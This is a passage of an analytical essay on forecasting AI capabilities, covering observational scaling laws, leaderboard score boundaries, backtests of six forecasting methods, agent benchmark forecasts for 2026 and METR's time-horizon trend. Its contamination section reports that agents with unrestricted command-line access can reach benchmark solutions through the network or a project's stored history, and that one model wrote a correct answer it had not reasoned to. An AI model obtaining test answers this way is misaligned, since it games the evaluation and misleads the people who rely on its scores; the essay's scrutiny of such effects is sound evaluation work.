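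If a task behaves like this, where a jump appears depends partly on chance, and one training run may show a jump that another lacks. That makes the backtests above harder to interpret. Snell and colleagues located the "true" jump from a single series of models, and Hu and colleagues had one large model in each of their two series. A small error on one run does not show how far off the same forecast would be on another. Repeating a large training run is usually too expensive, but small models are cheap enough to train many times, so a forecaster could estimate how the share of successful runs changes with size and then give the probability that the next large model will have the ability.

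## Observational scaling laws tested on later models

Most researchers cannot afford to train a series of models, but they can study models that others have released. An observational scaling law is a curve fitted to the published scores of many such models. It can use dozens of data points, whereas a single developer's series has three to five, and each new release provides another test. The main difficulty is that developers use different data and methods, so two models trained with the same compute can differ widely in ability.

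### Early forecasts from published scores

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) made an early forecast of this kind from the scores of eight GPT-3 models. The scores covered 11 categories of benchmark and were rescaled so that a score of zero matched random guessing. OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same amount of text, more than the small ones needed, so comparing them by size would have misrepresented the effect of compute. Finnveden therefore related scores to loss, then used a scaling law for loss to estimate the corresponding compute.

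Finnveden fitted both straight lines and S-curves and preferred the S-curves, but expected them to underestimate scores rather than overestimate them. Near-perfect scores seemed to need at least 1,000 times more compute, and would more likely than not arrive after a 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold increase.

Finnveden collected the forecast and two updates in a 2023 series of the same name. The updates checked the forecast but also changed it. The first, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), refitted the curves to include Google's PaLM. The second, in 2023, added GPT-4 and PaLM 2 and switched to the Chinchilla scaling law, which implied faster progress from the same scores.

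OpenAI had reported GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4 beat the curve on ARC Challenge, matched it on HellaSwag, and fell below it on Winogrande and DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, so on average it was on trend. This gives some support to the updated curves, but the evidence is only four scores from one model on nearly saturated tests, and it depends on an outside estimate of GPT-4's compute. It does not test the original 2020 curves.

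In a 2024 study, David Owen related BIG-Bench scores to compute using public models from several families. According to Pimpale and colleagues, he made the models more comparable by converting each one's compute into the smallest amount that would give the same loss under the Chinchilla law. This corrects for developers training a small model on extra text to make it cheaper to run, but not for better data.

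In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), Ye, Fu and colleagues tried to use past BIG-Bench results to predict performance for new combinations of model family, size, task and number of examples in the prompt. They also looked for a small set of tasks from which they could recover results on the rest. They found one that was as informative about new model families as BIG-Bench Hard, a standard selection of difficult tasks, but a third the size.

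This is closer to filling gaps in a table than to forecasting, because the model with the missing score may be no stronger than the others in the table. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) fills gaps in a much larger table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, where 76.7 percent of the scores are missing. It recommends an observational scaling law instead when the task is to predict a stronger model's scores from those of weaker models alone.

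### From a table of scores to a forecast

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, dealt with the differences between developers by replacing compute with a measure of general ability. Their method has five steps:

1. Make a table of 77 public models from 21 families and their scores on eight common benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English.
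2. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of benchmarks that account for most of the variation. The first component is roughly an average of all eight and explains nearly 80 percent. The second gives more weight to mathematics and code, and the third mainly to programming. Together the three explain about 97 percent.
3. Check that ability rises with compute within each family. The relationship is S = θ·log C + ν, where S is a model's position on a component and C is its training compute. The constants θ and ν differ between families, because some developers get more ability from the same compute.
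4. Fit an S-curve from the three components to the score on the target task: score = σ(β·S + α). Here S stands for all three components, β holds a weight for each, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps the result between 0 and 1.
5. Express the result as the compute that a model in Meta's Llama 2 family would need to do equally well, so that models from all families fit on one axis.

The first component has held up better than the others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applied the method with five components and found that the first explained 76 percent of the variation and was the only one that appeared to follow model size. Ruan and colleagues had found that the second and third components generally rose with compute too, though less regularly.

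### Backtests on emergent tasks

Ruan and colleagues used the method on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They argued that the apparent jumps would prove to be steep but smooth S-curves if dozens of models were plotted instead of about five. Their main examples were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. An appendix added two kinds of addition and a task on phonetic spelling. Wei and colleagues listed 67 emergent tasks from BIG-Bench alone, so these seven are a small sample.

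The researchers fitted the curves to models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. That left 47 models for fitting and 30 for testing. This cutoff made the arithmetic test trivial, because many of the models used for fitting already had nearly perfect scores. The researchers therefore cut the compute limit to a quarter of its original value, which left about 30 models for fitting, and removed the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K from the eight benchmarks. They made these changes after seeing the results, but the changes made the test harder.

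On all seven tasks, the components predicted the held-out models' performance better than compute or model size did. The forecast for phonetic spelling was the weakest, perhaps because none of the eight benchmarks measures a similar skill. When the researchers varied the cutoff widely, three components had lower overall error than the compute-based measures in seven of eight comparisons.

One setting, the number of components, did depend on the test data. Ruan and colleagues compared one to four components on the held-out models and kept three, partly because that number "consistently yielded the best performance across most of our experiments". Because there were only four options, this selection probably inflated the apparent accuracy just slightly.

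The choice of baseline matters more. To place a test model on the curve, the analyst needs its scores on ordinary benchmarks, which already give a good indication of how capable the model is. A baseline that uses only compute lacks this information, so a fairer comparison would be an S-curve based on one good benchmark or a simple average of the benchmark scores.

The paper's best-known result, a forecast of GPT-4's performance as an agent, has the same advantage and fewer test cases. Agent benchmarks measure whether a model can complete tasks that take many steps. Ruan and colleagues held out the top tenth of models on each of two such benchmarks, so they tested the forecasts on GPT-4 and Claude 2 for the first and only GPT-4 for the second. The forecasts were accurate. When they held out a fifth of the models on the first benchmark instead, the method somewhat underestimated the stronger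 ones.

### The registered formulas

As a stronger test of their method, the researchers published 11 fitted formulas with the paper in May 2024 and promised to check them on new models after four months. Four formulas covered the main emergent tasks, two covered the agent benchmarks, and five covered GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard under different ways of prompting, such as asking a model to reason step by step.

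The formula for unscrambling words, for example, is

ln(score/(1 − score)) = 2.00·log₁₀(C) − 6.11

where C is the equivalent Llama 2 compute in units of 10^21 FLOP. The table gives the scores that the four formulas for emergent tasks imply.

| Llama 2 compute (FLOP) | Unscrambling words | Persian questions | Two-digit multiplication | Three-digit subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 × 10^21 | 1% | 0.2% | 8% | 2% |
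| 8.4 × 10^22 | 9% | 2% | 46% | 84% |
| 8.4 × 10^23 | 44% | 16% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 8.4 × 10^24 | 85% | 66% | 99% | Nearly 100% |

By 1 September 2024, Ruan and colleagues had collected 20 new models from eight families. The largest was Llama 3.1 405B, trained with about 450 times the compute cutoff for the two language tasks. They report that the four formulas for emergent tasks extrapolated accurately. The forecasts for step-by-step prompting were reasonable, while those for plain prompting were "a bit off" but still better than forecasts from compute. They gave no results for the two agent formulas.

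The test on later models deserves credit because the weights, the number of components and the target tasks were all public before the new models' results, so the researchers could not adjust the curve to fit them. However, they had not set a threshold for success or a rule for choosing the new models in advance. Many of the 20 new models also came from the same developers as the models in the original table, so they are not 20 independent tests.

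The four tasks also differed in how hard they were to forecast. The subtraction formula predicts a score close to 100 percent for strong models, but anyone who knew that good models can subtract would have predicted the same. The language tasks are better evidence because the models could have scored either above or below the forecasts.

When the subtraction formula is written in terms of the original benchmarks, its largest weight by far is on XWinograd, a multilingual test in which a model works out what a pronoun refers to. A rise of ten percentage points on that test, with the other scores unchanged, would move the forecast for subtraction from 50 to 97 percent. Better understanding of pronouns is unlikely to improve subtraction, so the formula can work only as long as the benchmarks keep rising together. If a developer improved one skill in isolation, the forecast could be wrong.

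The registered test was also narrower than a forecast of what next year's models will be able to do. The formula converts a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks into a predicted score on another task, so it could be applied to Llama 3.1 only after that model was released and tested on those benchmarks. Researchers can use it to judge whether a new benchmark will track general ability, or whether a prompting technique will still help stronger models, but it can't predict when a capability will appear or give warning before the model exists.

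A forecaster could try to fill this gap with the link between compute and ability in step 3, but the constants in that link belong to an existing family. Pimpale and colleagues point out that this approach leaves out improvements in methods between families, so it would underestimate future scores. They try to solve this by predicting the first component from release dates, as the next section describes.

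### A moving boundary for the best models

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) returns to compute as the predictor but changes what is predicted, estimating how high the best later versions of base models score for a given amount of base-model compute. Companies and hobbyists make these versions by training a base model further to follow instructions or solve problems, and one base model usually has many. The study uses thousands of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and six of the leaderboard's benchmarks.

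They estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute instead of the maximum. The maximum tends to rise as people submit more models, even if nobody's methods improve, and a single suspicious result can determine it. One model with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48 percent on hard mathematics problems, while the next best model built on the same base model scored 8 percent.

The researchers fitted the 98th percentile with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises with compute and then levels off. They used a smoothed version of quantile loss, also called pinball loss. A model that scores above the curve adds 0.98 times the gap to the total error, and a model below it adds 0.02 times the gap. Raising the curve slightly therefore lowers the error by 0.98 times the rise for each model above it and increases the error by 0.02 times the rise for each model below. These effects balance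 when 2 percent of models lie above the curve.

The team then divided the models into four periods: up to June 2024, and the three quarters from July 2024 to March 2025. In three rolling tests, they fitted a boundary to one period and scored it on the next. Calibration error measures how far the share of models below the boundary falls from the intended 98 percent. The table gives averages over the three tests and six benchmarks.

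| Boundary | Calibration error, same period | Calibration error, next period | Quantile loss, next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant for all compute levels | 4.12% | 3.60% | 0.00623 |
| A separate constant for each range of compute | 1.66% | 2.81% | 0.00500 |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.83% | 2.41% | 0.00492 |
| Sigmoid | 1.84% | 2.21% | 0.00493 |

The second row shows a mild sign of overfitting. The separate constants had the lowest calibration error in-sample, but their error grew the most in the next period. The sigmoid has only four constants in total, and its error grew by less than half a percentage point. Its other settings made little difference to the results, so the researchers probably didn't find its advantage by searching through many versions.

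### How much a constant explains

Calibration error is a poor way to compare the sigmoid with a constant that ignores compute. The sigmoid's error is only modestly lower, at 2.21 percent against 3.60 percent. However, a useless boundary drawn at a perfect score would have a lower error than the sigmoid. Every model would score at or below that boundary, so its coverage would be 100 percent instead of 98 and its calibration error would be exactly 2 percent.

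The same limit makes the constant look better than it is. Almost no models with little compute come near it, but the error there can never exceed two percentage points. Its serious errors occur at high compute, where too many models exceed it. Chance also keeps the sigmoid's error from falling much further. In a range with 50 models, one more or one fewer model above the line changes the coverage by two points, so even the true boundary would often appear to be off by that much.

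Quantile loss is a better guide because it also penalizes a boundary that is far too high. The sigmoid's quantile loss was 21 percent lower than the constant's, so knowing a model's compute helps. Most of this gain came from using compute at all rather than from the curve's shape. The separate constants did almost as well as the sigmoid, and the flexible curve did very slightly better.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately scored each boundary only at levels of compute that appeared in both periods, because they were testing whether the best score at a given level of compute stays the same over time. The tests therefore don't measure how well a boundary extrapolates to larger models, and one that passed could still be badly wrong for a model ten times larger.

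Even as tests of stability over time, they were fairly easy. Each covered a gap of about three months, and many of the same base models appeared on both sides. The paper lists the base models used at least ten times in each period. In the last period, 990 of the 1,115 models built on the listed bases, or 89 percent, used a base that was also listed for the period before. Most of the later models were therefore new versions of base models already in the earlier data, with exactly the same base-model compute.

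On four of the six benchmarks, which test knowledge and various kinds of reasoning, calibration error stayed within two percentage points. A boundary that is too high can never miss by more than two points, so this result shows only that newer models did not exceed the boundary in large numbers. Many did exceed it on hard mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on following instructions, especially in the first test. The boundary for mathematics kept moving upwards.

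The size of that movement matters to anyone who plans with the method. When the researchers fitted one boundary to all periods together, they estimated that 10^24 FLOP of base-model compute could produce a score of 54 percent on hard mathematics. They also fitted a boundary that could change with time, using parameter count instead of compute, and their estimate of the attainable score for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3 percent at the start of the record to 94 percent at the end. Training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP, so the estimates of 54 and 94 percent apply to similar models but differ by 40 points.

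An earlier version of the leaderboard was less stable. Scores on several of its benchmarks jumped between the first two periods, and by the third all six had stopped improving. Only one, MMLU, still rose clearly with compute. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks were too old or that test questions had leaked into training data. The method would have looked worse in the same rolling tests on this version, so the 2.21 percent figure applies to one set of benchmarks over about a year.

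The researchers also tested 2,400 models that were missing from the leaderboard, including some released up to a year after it closed in March 2025. They published the results as a dataset called Proteus-2k. It includes new base models such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which makes it a harder test than the three rolling ones. The old boundaries still lay above the best new scores on every benchmark except mathematics, where the strongest new results came from high-compute models. This is good evidence that the boundaries were not too low on the other five benchmarks, but weaker evidence that they were accurate, because boundaries far too high would also have stayed above the new scores.

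For a budget of 10^24 FLOP, the paper gives boundaries of 83 percent on following instructions, 70 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, 56 percent on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), 54 percent on mathematics and on multistep reasoning, and 42 percent on graduate-level science questions. These numbers can be treated as registered predictions and tested on models released since then. A fair test would count how many new models score above each boundary and also measure quantile loss, which penalizes boundaries that are too high.

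## Six forecasting methods compared on 38 models

Forecasting a future model's capabilities requires an input whose future value is known or easy to estimate. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues compared two such inputs, training compute and release date, in a backtest of six methods. They then used one of the methods to forecast how AI agents would score on three benchmarks in January 2026. That date has passed, so the method's errors in the backtest can be compared with its errors on a real forecast.

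### The methods and their backtest errors

A one-step method fits an S-curve from the input to the benchmark score. A two-step method first fits a straight line from the input to a measure of general ability, then an S-curve from that measure to the score. For that measure, the team tried both the first principal component of the models' benchmark scores, as Ruan and colleagues did, and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. Each of the two inputs could be used directly or through either measure, which makes six methods.

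The data covered 38 models with downloadable weights and the same six leaderboard benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues later used for their boundaries. The team scored the methods only on frontier models, in three rolling tests. A frontier model was one that no earlier model outscored, for methods based on release date, or that no model with less compute outscored, for methods based on compute. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.082 means about eight percentage points.

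| Intermediate measure | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| First principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date did better than compute in both two-step versions and slightly worse in the one-step version. The method that first predicted Elo from compute was the worst by far. Since both Elo methods use the same kind of second step, most of the extra error probably came from predicting Elo from compute. This problem was not visible in the original fit to the full data, where each of the four straight lines explained more than 91 percent of the variation among frontier models.

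The team also tested the second step alone, on all models and not just frontier ones. The errors were 0.068 for the principal component, 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for release date. Release date predicts a single model's performance poorly because developers keep releasing small models alongside large ones. It works better for the frontier, where it reflects both growing compute and improving methods.

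Pimpale and colleagues avoided leakage in the principal component by leaving out the benchmark they were predicting and using only models available at the time of the supposed forecast. The Elo ratings are less protected against leakage because the data contain one rating per model, so an early model's rating may reflect votes that people cast after the forecast date.

The backtest's main weakness is its small size. The 38 models span about 18 months, and some test windows lasted only two months. The authors warn that they have little evidence about longer periods. The backtest also has few frontier models. Under the release-date rule, the paper's MMLU-Pro data include only four across all three test windows. Some scores also look wrong. Qwen2.5-72B has a score of 1 percent on hard mathematics problems, compared with 38 percent for its predecessor, Qwen2-72B.

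None of the six methods was a simple baseline, such as repeating the best score so far. The errors therefore show which method did best, but not how much any of them improved on such a baseline.

### Could luck explain the best result?

The expected maximum formula from finance gives a rough answer. It assumes the methods are equally good and their measured errors differ only because of independent, normally distributed noise. In forecasting, the lucky winner has an unusually low error rather than an unusually high Sharpe ratio.

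The six errors average 0.1205, with a standard deviation of 0.0406. The lowest, 0.082, is 0.95 standard deviations below the average. If all six methods had equal skill, the lowest error would be about 1.27 standard deviations below the average (the exact value for six draws; the large-N formula gives 1.30). The best method therefore beat the average by less than luck alone would usually produce.

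Removing the method that goes from compute to Elo reverses the answer:

| Methods included | Average error | Standard deviation | Winner's distance below average | Distance expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.1205 | 0.0406 | 0.95 | 1.27 |
| Without compute to Elo | 0.1052 | 0.0175 | 1.33 | 1.16 |

The answer is so sensitive because the standard deviation comes from only six numbers, and one of them accounts for 71 percent of the squared deviation. Leaving it out cuts the standard deviation by more than half, while the winner's distance from the average shrinks by less, from 0.039 to 0.023.

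Even the second row is weak evidence of skill. If five methods were equally good, the best one's expected distance would be 1.16, with a standard deviation of about 0.67 across data sets, so 1.33 is an ordinary result. Estimating the standard deviation of the errors from the same few errors also raises the distances expected from luck, to about 1.33 for six methods and 1.24 for five. After that correction, the distance for the winner among five is very close to what luck alone would produce.

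The six methods are also not independent, because they use the same models, benchmarks and type of S-curve. An error common to all six would raise every score equally and leave the comparison unchanged, but the methods overlap unevenly, with some pairs sharing a first step and others a second. If the six behaved like three independent methods, luck alone would put the best about 0.85 standard deviations below the average, so the winner's score, 0.95 below, would look slightly better than chance.

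The six methods may still not be equally good. There are sensible reasons to prefer release date to compute, but six averages are too few to test them. The calculation also counts only the trials in the table, although the team could have chosen other curves, other definitions of the frontier or other ways of dating models.

Developers no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models, and many of those models lack the benchmark scores needed for the principal component. Release date and Elo were available for almost all of them, so the team used the method based on those two, which had the second-lowest error, 0.095. Because the team chose it mainly for data availability, selection did little to bias its measured error, and 0.095 is a fairer estimate of future error than the lowest of the six errors would be.

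### CSCV across six benchmarks

CSCV needs more than the six averages. It needs the error of each method on each benchmark, which a reader could calculate from the team's public code. The benchmarks can then take the place of blocks of time:

1. Make a table with a row for each benchmark and a column for each method. Divide each row by its average, so that benchmarks with a wide range of scores do not dominate. In this data, scores for following instructions run from 24 to 87 percent, while those for multistep reasoning run only from 33 to 51 percent.
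2. List the 20 ways of choosing three of the six benchmarks. The chosen three are in-sample and the other three are out-of-sample.
3. Rank each split's in-sample winner out-of-sample and calculate PBO as usual. If the winner comes fourth best of the six, for example, its relative rank is 3/7 and its logit is −0.29, so the split counts as a failure.

This procedure uses ranks, so it avoids the outlier problem. If the compute-to-Elo method always came last, removing it would not change the estimate.

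The result would still be coarse because each split changes PBO by five percentage points, so a 5 percent limit would allow only one failure. Bailey and colleagues advise using far more than ten trials when PBO values below 10 percent matter, but this comparison has six. The benchmarks also measure overlapping abilities, so the blocks contain less information than six unrelated tests would. A high PBO might mean only that the leading methods are almost equally good.

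A low PBO would show that a method chosen on three benchmarks also works on the other three. That would be useful evidence, because the team planned to apply a method tested on question answering to agents. But it would not show that the method works in later periods, because both halves of every split cover the same models over the same 18 months. If AI progress sped up afterwards, none of the 20 splits could reveal it. An analyst could use periods as blocks instead, but the backtest has only three test windows, each with very few frontier models.

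### The forecasts for January 2026

For the real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues chose three benchmarks that require a model to use tools over many steps. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven machine learning research tasks, scored so that 0 matches the starting solution and 1 matches a human expert. The team tested 17 models on the first two benchmarks, and METR supplied scores for eight models on RE-Bench.

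An agent's score depends on its scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and instructions. The team's scaffold was deliberately plain, with two command-line tools, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified with it, but 62.2 percent with the best public scaffold. The team therefore made a "low elicitation" forecast using only results from the plain scaffold, and a "high elicitation" forecast that added the best results from public leaderboards. RE-Bench has only one forecast because it had no public leaderboard results.

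These were registered predictions, since the paper gave the method, targets and date almost a year ahead. The table compares them with the starting scores and best results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start of 2025 | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best result by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
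| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecast was six points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. It narrowly beat repeating the starting score on SWE-bench Verified, which would have missed by nine points, and clearly beat it on Cybench, where the miss would have been 47 points. Other forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were also too high. The median forecast in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed was 88 percent. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports a forecast of 85 percent for mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5 percent.

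Both percentages in the last column come from one model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic tested it on 39 of the 40 Cybench tasks in November 2025 and reported a first-attempt score of 82 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months earlier, had scored 60 percent. The size of the forecast error on Cybench therefore depends heavily on a single release.

The RE-Bench result is harder to compare with its forecast. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the test on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.13. Google left out two of the seven tasks because they needed internet access. It gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each remaining task and used the best attempt on all but one task. The data behind the forecast were measured differently. They give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 0.51, while Epoch AI lists 0.61 for the same model at the end of 2024. The forecast was probably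 too low, but some of the 0.40 gap comes from differences in how Google and METR measured performance.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a third version of the benchmark, converts METR's records to passes and failures, which gives scores of 62 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97 percent for its successor, Opus 4.6. These scores do not settle the matter because they are on a different scale from the forecast.

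### When SWE-bench Verified passed 90 percent

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that, with high elicitation, a model would score 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95 percent interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, on 7 April 2026, about a month after the forecast date. The model scored 93.9 percent, according to a comment in the LessWrong forum discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*.

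This is a good result, but the choice of threshold helped. The team had picked 90 percent as an arbitrary marker of strong performance. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 80.8 percent in February, and two months later the best score jumped by about 13 points, passing every threshold from 81 to 93 percent on the same day. The method had forecast 87 percent for January, so with that threshold it would have been about three months early.

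The interval of almost two years is a fairer guide to what the method could do. The team calculated it by refitting the curves to 10,000 random resamples of the data. The interval reflects how much the date depends on which models are in the sample, but not the error that would come from choosing the wrong curve or from a change in how developers train models.

The low-elicitation forecast did much worse. It predicted a score of 90 percent in January 2028, which was at least 16 months too late. By 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed three models above 96 percent, led by Claude Opus 5 at 97.0 percent. All three used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives a model only a command line.

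### Scaffolds and reasoning models

By January 2026, the low-elicitation forecast of 54 percent had already proved much too low. *AI in 2025*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, lists both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 at 74 percent in November 2025. Their developers reported 76.2 and 80.9 percent respectively, so the lower figures probably come from a simpler, shared scaffold. SWE-bench has a leaderboard of this kind, Bash Only, for comparing models on equal terms. In Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, which uses a small subset of the problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72 percent with a standard scaffold.

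This miss of about 20 points is more than twice the method's average backtest error of 9.5 points. It is also the fairest comparison with the backtest, because the backtest leaderboard tested every model in the same way, as the plain scaffold did. The high-elicitation forecast came closer, even though it mixed scores from many different scaffolds.

The forecasts implied that a plain scaffold would still lower a model's score by 33 points in January 2026. If the 74 percent figure did come from a plain scaffold, it lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about seven points. A likely reason for the smaller gap is that developers had begun to train models for this kind of work, so the models needed less help from the scaffold. The team had only early results, which could not have shown how quickly the gap would close.

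Scaffolds still mattered for some models. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compared a plain command-line scaffold with OpenAI's own on a harder set of software problems. OpenAI's scaffold raised the score by about four points for GPT-5.4 and 25 points for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher with the plain scaffold than Anthropic had reported. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores rose significantly in February 2026 after Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits. A forecast of "the best score" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scaffold and the budget.

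Reasoning models are the other likely cause, as the paper had warned. Only two of the 17 models in its agent data, o1-mini and o1, were reasoning models. Extra thinking during a test can help a great deal. On SWE-rebench, which tests models on recent software problems, high-effort reasoning nearly doubled the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

However, longer thinking cannot explain everything, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified without extended thinking and 80.6 percent with it. The training behind reasoning models may have made them better agents even when they do not think at length. In either case, the data did not include the cause. The five other methods used much the same data, so choosing one of them would probably not have prevented the miss.

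The Elo step also suggests faster progress. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* reported a rating of 1501 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The highest rating in the study's agent data was 1335, for o1 in December 2024, which was 79 points above the best model 13 months earlier. A rise of 166 points in the next 11 months would be about two and a half times as fast.

Pimpale and colleagues warn that Elo ratings are meaningful only within one pool of models, so the two numbers may not be comparable. If they are, the line from date to Elo was probably too low, while the curve from Elo to the best SWE-bench scores was too high. The two errors would have partly cancelled, and some of the high-elicitation forecast's accuracy would be due to luck.

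The line also depended on how the team dated the models. The team dated a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to March 2022, apparently because an earlier model in the same family came out then. No other model in the agent data is older than November 2023. With so few frontier models, one point that early can noticeably change the slope of a straight line.

### Test answers in the training data

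SWE-bench Verified uses public problems with public solutions, so a model may have seen some of the answers during training. Anthropic filters its training data to prevent this but admits that the filters are imperfect. It found reworded questions and official solutions from another benchmark, a mathematics competition, still in the data. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned its way to a wrong answer and then wrote down the correct one.

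An agent can also find answers during the test. The Center for AI Safety says that agents with unrestricted command-line access can reach solutions through the network or in a project's stored history. It names mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold behind the 97 percent result, as one that gives this access. Vals AI's figures do not show whether any model found answers this way.

Newer problems give a lower estimate of ability. Gemini 3 Pro solved 56.5 percent of SWE-rebench's problems for December 2025, compared with 76.2 percent of those in SWE-bench Verified. Some of that difference may come from leaked answers and some from harder problems, but the two scores alone aren't enough to determine how much comes from each.

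Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified contain errors. It also found that the models it had tested by then had together solved only 87 percent. Scores of 96 and 97 percent are therefore surprisingly high. Models may be able to pass many of the faulty problems, or the error estimate may have been too high. Some models may also have seen the expected solutions. In that case, the team's high-elicitation forecast of 90 percent would have been nearly right about the benchmark score but too early about the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

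## The METR time-horizon trend and its rival curves

A benchmark scored from 0 to 100 percent can't measure further progress once models near the maximum score. METR wanted a measure that could keep rising and could place GPT-2 and a modern coding agent on the same plot. It chose the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. Some forecasters have since built timeline models on the trend, and more than a year of later results is now available to test it.

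### From task results to a trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Most came from HCAST, a set of software, machine learning and security tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench and take eight hours each. The other 66, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, take between one and 30 seconds. The team timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean time of successful attempts as a task's length.

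Each AI agent then attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, the team fitted the curve

p = σ(β·(log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, and σ is the S-curve that turns any number into a probability. The constant h is the agent's time horizon, because a task of exactly that length gives σ(0), or 50 percent. The constant β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so the agent's chance is σ(−1.2), or 23 percent. Its chance reaches 80 percent at 12 minutes. The real gap is similar, with 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones.

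When a model has a 50 percent chance of success on tasks of a given length, its chance usually varies from task to task. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date for 12 frontier models. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. On the fitted line, it doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240. The line explained 98 percent of the variation (an R² of 0.98) in the version of the result that later critics quote, and R² was at least 0.96 however the team varied the data and method.

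An R² that high shows that growth was roughly exponential over six years, but it can't show whether the pace had recently changed. When a quantity grows several thousandfold, almost any steadily rising curve explains most of its variation. Suppose that, with no noise, the horizon doubled every seven months for five years and then every four months for one year. With one model every six months, a single straight line on a log scale would still have an R² of 0.99.

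### Choices made with the data in view

Kwa and colleagues report that they first measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on HCAST and RE-Bench alone. The horizon doubled about every six months across all nine models, but about every three months among the 2024 models alone. A forecast would have depended heavily on the start date, so the team wrote the short tasks, which let them add GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and extend the record back to 2019.

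The team therefore chose the start date after looking at the data, and that choice made the forecast slower. There are good reasons not to hold it against them. The task writers had not seen how any AI performed when they wrote the short tasks, and they dropped only five, because more than one person had failed them. The extension also served as a small test, since a line through the later models, extended backwards, agreed with the three older ones within the margin of error. But that margin was wide. The later models gave a doubling time of 172 days on the longer tasks, and after four years that rate gives a time horizon nearly three times as long as the 207-day rate does.

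The three older models strongly affect the slope because they were released so much earlier than the others, so the fitted line changes slowly as new models are added. The older models' horizons come almost entirely from tasks of 30 seconds or less, because they failed almost all the longer ones.

The 80 percent horizon doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success level mattered little. The team also tried removing RE-Bench, reweighting the tasks, changing the estimates of human time and giving partial credit. It used these checks to decide on its method, so they count as trials. But choosing among trials inflates a result only if their results differ, and most of these produced similar slopes.

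The shape of the curve affected distant forecasts more than any other choice. Linear and hyperbolic growth both fitted poorly. Kwa and colleagues considered curves that speed up or level off but didn't adopt them, because 12 models seemed too few to support extra parameters. This was a reasonable protection against overfitting, but it left the forecast unable to represent a change of pace. They attributed most of their uncertainty to such changes and to doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work.

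### How the trend did on later models

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, dated 19 March 2025, reported the seven-month doubling time and forecast that in under five years AI agents would complete a large fraction of software tasks that take people days or weeks. Models released since then therefore test a prediction published in advance, although METR had not specified which tasks it would use to measure them.

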